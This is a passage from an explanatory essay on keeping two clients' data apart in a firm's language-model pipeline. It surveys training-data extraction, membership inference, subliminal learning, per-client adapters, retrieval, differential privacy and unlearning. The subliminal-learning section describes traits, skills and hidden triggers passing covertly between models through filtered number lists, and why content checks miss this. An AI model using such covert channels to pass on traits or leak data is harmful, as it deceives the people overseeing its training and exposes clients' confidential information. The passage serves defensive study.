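For a role working for client A, this means that the firm could replace all of client B's files and retrain the model, and the probability of every answer would stay exactly the same. A single model trained on both clients' files will almost certainly fail this test.

### Recovering training data

The failure matters in practice because models can reveal what they learned. Tiwari and colleagues cite successful extraction of training data from image generators and language models, including language models in commercial use. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) calls the leakage of confidential training data to unauthorized users a critical risk of training on a company's internal data.

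An attacker may be able to learn confidential information from a model without recovering the text itself. In a membership inference attack, he tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. If he can tell that the firm's model has been trained on a draft contract between client A and a pipeline operator, he knows that the two are negotiating. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses such attacks to test access control, by measuring how well an attacker can distinguish the domains a user may read from the others.

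### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also pass a trait to another model through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training.

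Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 training examples for each student. The effect appeared again, but its strength varied. In one test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of their answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. Some animals became less popular after training that should have promoted them, and Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect. Training on chess moves also passed on the traits, though less strongly than training on numbers.

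Abilities can also transfer this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to count letters in words, which it did with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student with the same base model then trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. In a variant that trained only one type of layer in both models, the student reached 59.8 per cent. A control student that learned from the untrained model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent.

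Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to a common shortcut in training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights *W*₀, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices that share a small dimension *r*, the rank, and α controls the size of the correction. In one series of tests by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training, 50.4 per cent after training at rank 32, and only 10.3 per cent after training at rank 512. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9 per cent when they left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

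*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not require LoRA, nor a teacher and student with the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Other tests between different models found no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 2.0 per cent of answers before training on numbers from another model family and 1.2 per cent after. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* also did not transfer to a student with a different base model. The type of training text may explain part of the disagreement, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary language can carry a trait between architectures where numbers mostly fail. The firm should therefore not count on a change of base model as a barrier.

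These experiments transferred preferences, skills and hidden triggers, and they show that checking the content of training data is not enough to prevent such transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The experiments don't show that a list of numbers could transmit a merger plan.

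Denning's join handles this case better than a content filter. If the weights of A's model have the label (restricted, {A}), so does everything the model writes, including a list of random numbers. The monitor then keeps the list out of the training data for B's model without finding anything suspicious in it.

A firm that has already trained a student model on data from a teacher with an unwanted trait may be able to find the trait afterwards. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how several datasets from the same teacher change a student's weights. The trait pushes the weights in the same direction each time, while the effects of the particular tasks vary. Egan and colleagues used this shared direction to recover animal preferences without knowing what to look for. They suppressed the preferences by removing that direction, with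 almost no effect on the student's other work.

### An adapter for each label

Developers can restore separation inside the model by giving each label its own weights. These can take the form of an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose other weights stay fixed. Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and train one adapter on each security domain, so A's files can change only A's adapter. This requires *m* adapters for *m* domains, whereas a separate model for every combination of permissions would require up to 2ᵐ models, or about a thousand trillion for 50 domains.

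For each query, ordinary code first rules out the adapters the user is not allowed to use. It then picks the three most relevant permitted adapters by comparing the query with a numerical summary of each permitted domain. The three adapted models run in parallel, and the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to the models that predicted the preceding text well.

The choice of adapters must not depend on forbidden data. Many existing designs train the component that chooses adapters on all the data, so its choices could reveal something about B's files even if it never picks B's adapter. Tiwari and colleagues describe a method that groups similar domains and recalculates the centre of each group from only the domains the user may read.

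They tested the design on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 50 Reddit forums as the domains and 500 combinations of permissions. The figures show how far perplexity fell below that of a model trained only on public data, so a larger reduction is better:

| Model | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adapters, user may read one forum | 11.5% |
| Adapters, user may read all 50 | 38% |
| Adapters merged into one before running, user may read all 50 | 29% |
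| One model trained on all 50, with no barrier | 48% |

The reduction was 44 to 62 per cent on code from 79 repositories, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75 per cent without a barrier. Replies took at most 1.9 per cent longer, but only because the system ran the three adapted models at once on three processors, each using up to 13 per cent more memory. Merging the adapters avoids the need for extra processors but loses some of the improvement.

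Several later systems use the same idea. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides a collection of documents among adapters so that an organisation can control access to each part and delete it later. *SecureLLM* (2024) trains one adapter for each data store and combines those that match the user's permissions. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), organisations train their modules separately on their own premises, so client A would not have to hand over its files.

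Each adapter is a labeled object, so the earlier rules apply to it. The firm can label A's adapter (restricted, {A}) and let only the evaluator load the adapter trained on scoring criteria. In the operator's record, loading A's adapter has to count as reading A's files.

The monitor should choose which adapter to load, and no text in the context should affect that choice. The system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) selects an adapter when the prompt contains the right key, so anyone who obtains the key can use the adapter. The paper leaves protection against attackers who adapt to the system for later work, and notes that the system controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned. If someone puts a letter from B in the training data for A, A's adapter may repeat it to people who work for A.

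### Keeping secrets out of training

The firm can avoid most of these difficulties by training only on public data and supplying client files when a session needs them. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, uses a search program to find relevant documents and put them in the model's context. The documents stay in labelled files, so the monitor can check each one before it enters the context and record the access, and the system can stop using files the firm has deleted. Tiwari and colleagues accept that existing access controls can largely handle this case, and designed their adapters for models that must learn from the data.

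Retrieval cannot replace everything training does. Each retrieved document lengthens the context and adds to the computation needed for a reply, which limits how much a session can use. Tiwari and colleagues expect training to remain better for learning a client's terminology or house style, and for combining lessons from a large archive. They also cite evidence that models often use retrieved text poorly without extra training. If the firm trains its search program or language model on both clients' files to improve retrieval, it again puts both clients' information into the same weights, which it was using retrieval to avoid.

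A search program with too much access can also leak directly. Bhatt and colleagues warn that retrieval adds to the risk from a model trained on confidential data. Retrieval through the monitor is still the better choice for the firm's pipeline, which works on one client's job at a time and needs facts from a modest number of files.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy allows hidden data to affect the output, but only up to a fixed limit. Tiwari and colleagues use the idea to define ε-noninterference, which they propose for future work and have not built. Suppose *D* and *D*′ agree on all the data the user may read, and let *P*_D(*O*) be the probability that the answer belongs to a set *O* after training on *D*. For every query and every such set,

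*e*^(−ε) ≤ *P*_D(*O*) / *P*_D′(*O*) ≤ *e*^ε.

If ε is 0, the probabilities must be equal, which is ordinary noninterference. Suppose the model would answer "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time if client A were planning no merger. With ε = 0.1, no probability may change by a factor of more than about 1.105. The 40 per cent chance of "no" may therefore fall only to 36.2 per cent, so a planned merger could raise the chance of "yes" to at most 63.8 per cent. If the limit applies to each answer separately, the values of ε add up, so 240 answers have a combined ε of 24. If the firm instead adds enough random noise during training for the weights to meet the limit, one ε covers every answer the model gives.

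Standard differential privacy compares collections that differ in one training example, but the firm wants to hide a whole file. ε grows in proportion to the number of examples being hidden. If A's merger file consists of 80 documents and ε is 0.1 for each document, ε is 8 for the file. The guarantee would then allow the probability of an answer to rise by a factor of *e*⁸, or about 2,981, for example from 0.03 per cent without the file to 89 per cent with it.

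Stronger limits require more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-2 lost between 1 and 40 per cent of its accuracy with an ε of 8 for a single example. Their smallest Reddit domain had about 3,000 examples, so its combined ε would be 24,000, which is too large to give any meaningful protection. Differential privacy also hides A's files from everyone, including the roles that work for A. It suits a service with millions of users who each contribute a little data, where an adapter for every user would cost too much.

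### What unlearning can certify

If client A leaves the firm, it may ask for its data to be removed from the model. Machine unlearning is meant to do this without retraining the whole model from scratch. Some methods change the weights to cancel the influence of A's data. Others split the training data into parts before training, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. The firm then has to retrain only the model that learned from A's files.

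The firm cannot cancel the effect of A's document by subtracting the change it made, because that change also affected how far B's document moved the weight. In the one-weight model, A's document moved *w* from 0 to 5, and B's then moved it to 4.5. Subtracting A's change of 5 would leave −0.5, but a model trained only on B's document would have ended at 2.

Retraining without A's files gives the strongest guarantee of removal, because those files then have no influence on the new weights. Deleting A's adapter gives an equally strong guarantee and takes much less computation, provided that A's data never influenced any other part of the system. Methods that only adjust the existing weights can at best be proven to produce a result close to that of retraining. Asking the model about A is a useful test, but it can't prove that the information is gone, since a different question might still bring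 out the answer.

Unlearning is also too slow to serve as a Chinese Wall. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish it from access control because unlearning handles occasional deletions, whereas permissions can change with every query. An unlearning certificate for one model also does not cover other models that learned from it. If the firm used A's model to write training examples for another model, it has to trace those examples and retrain the second model too.
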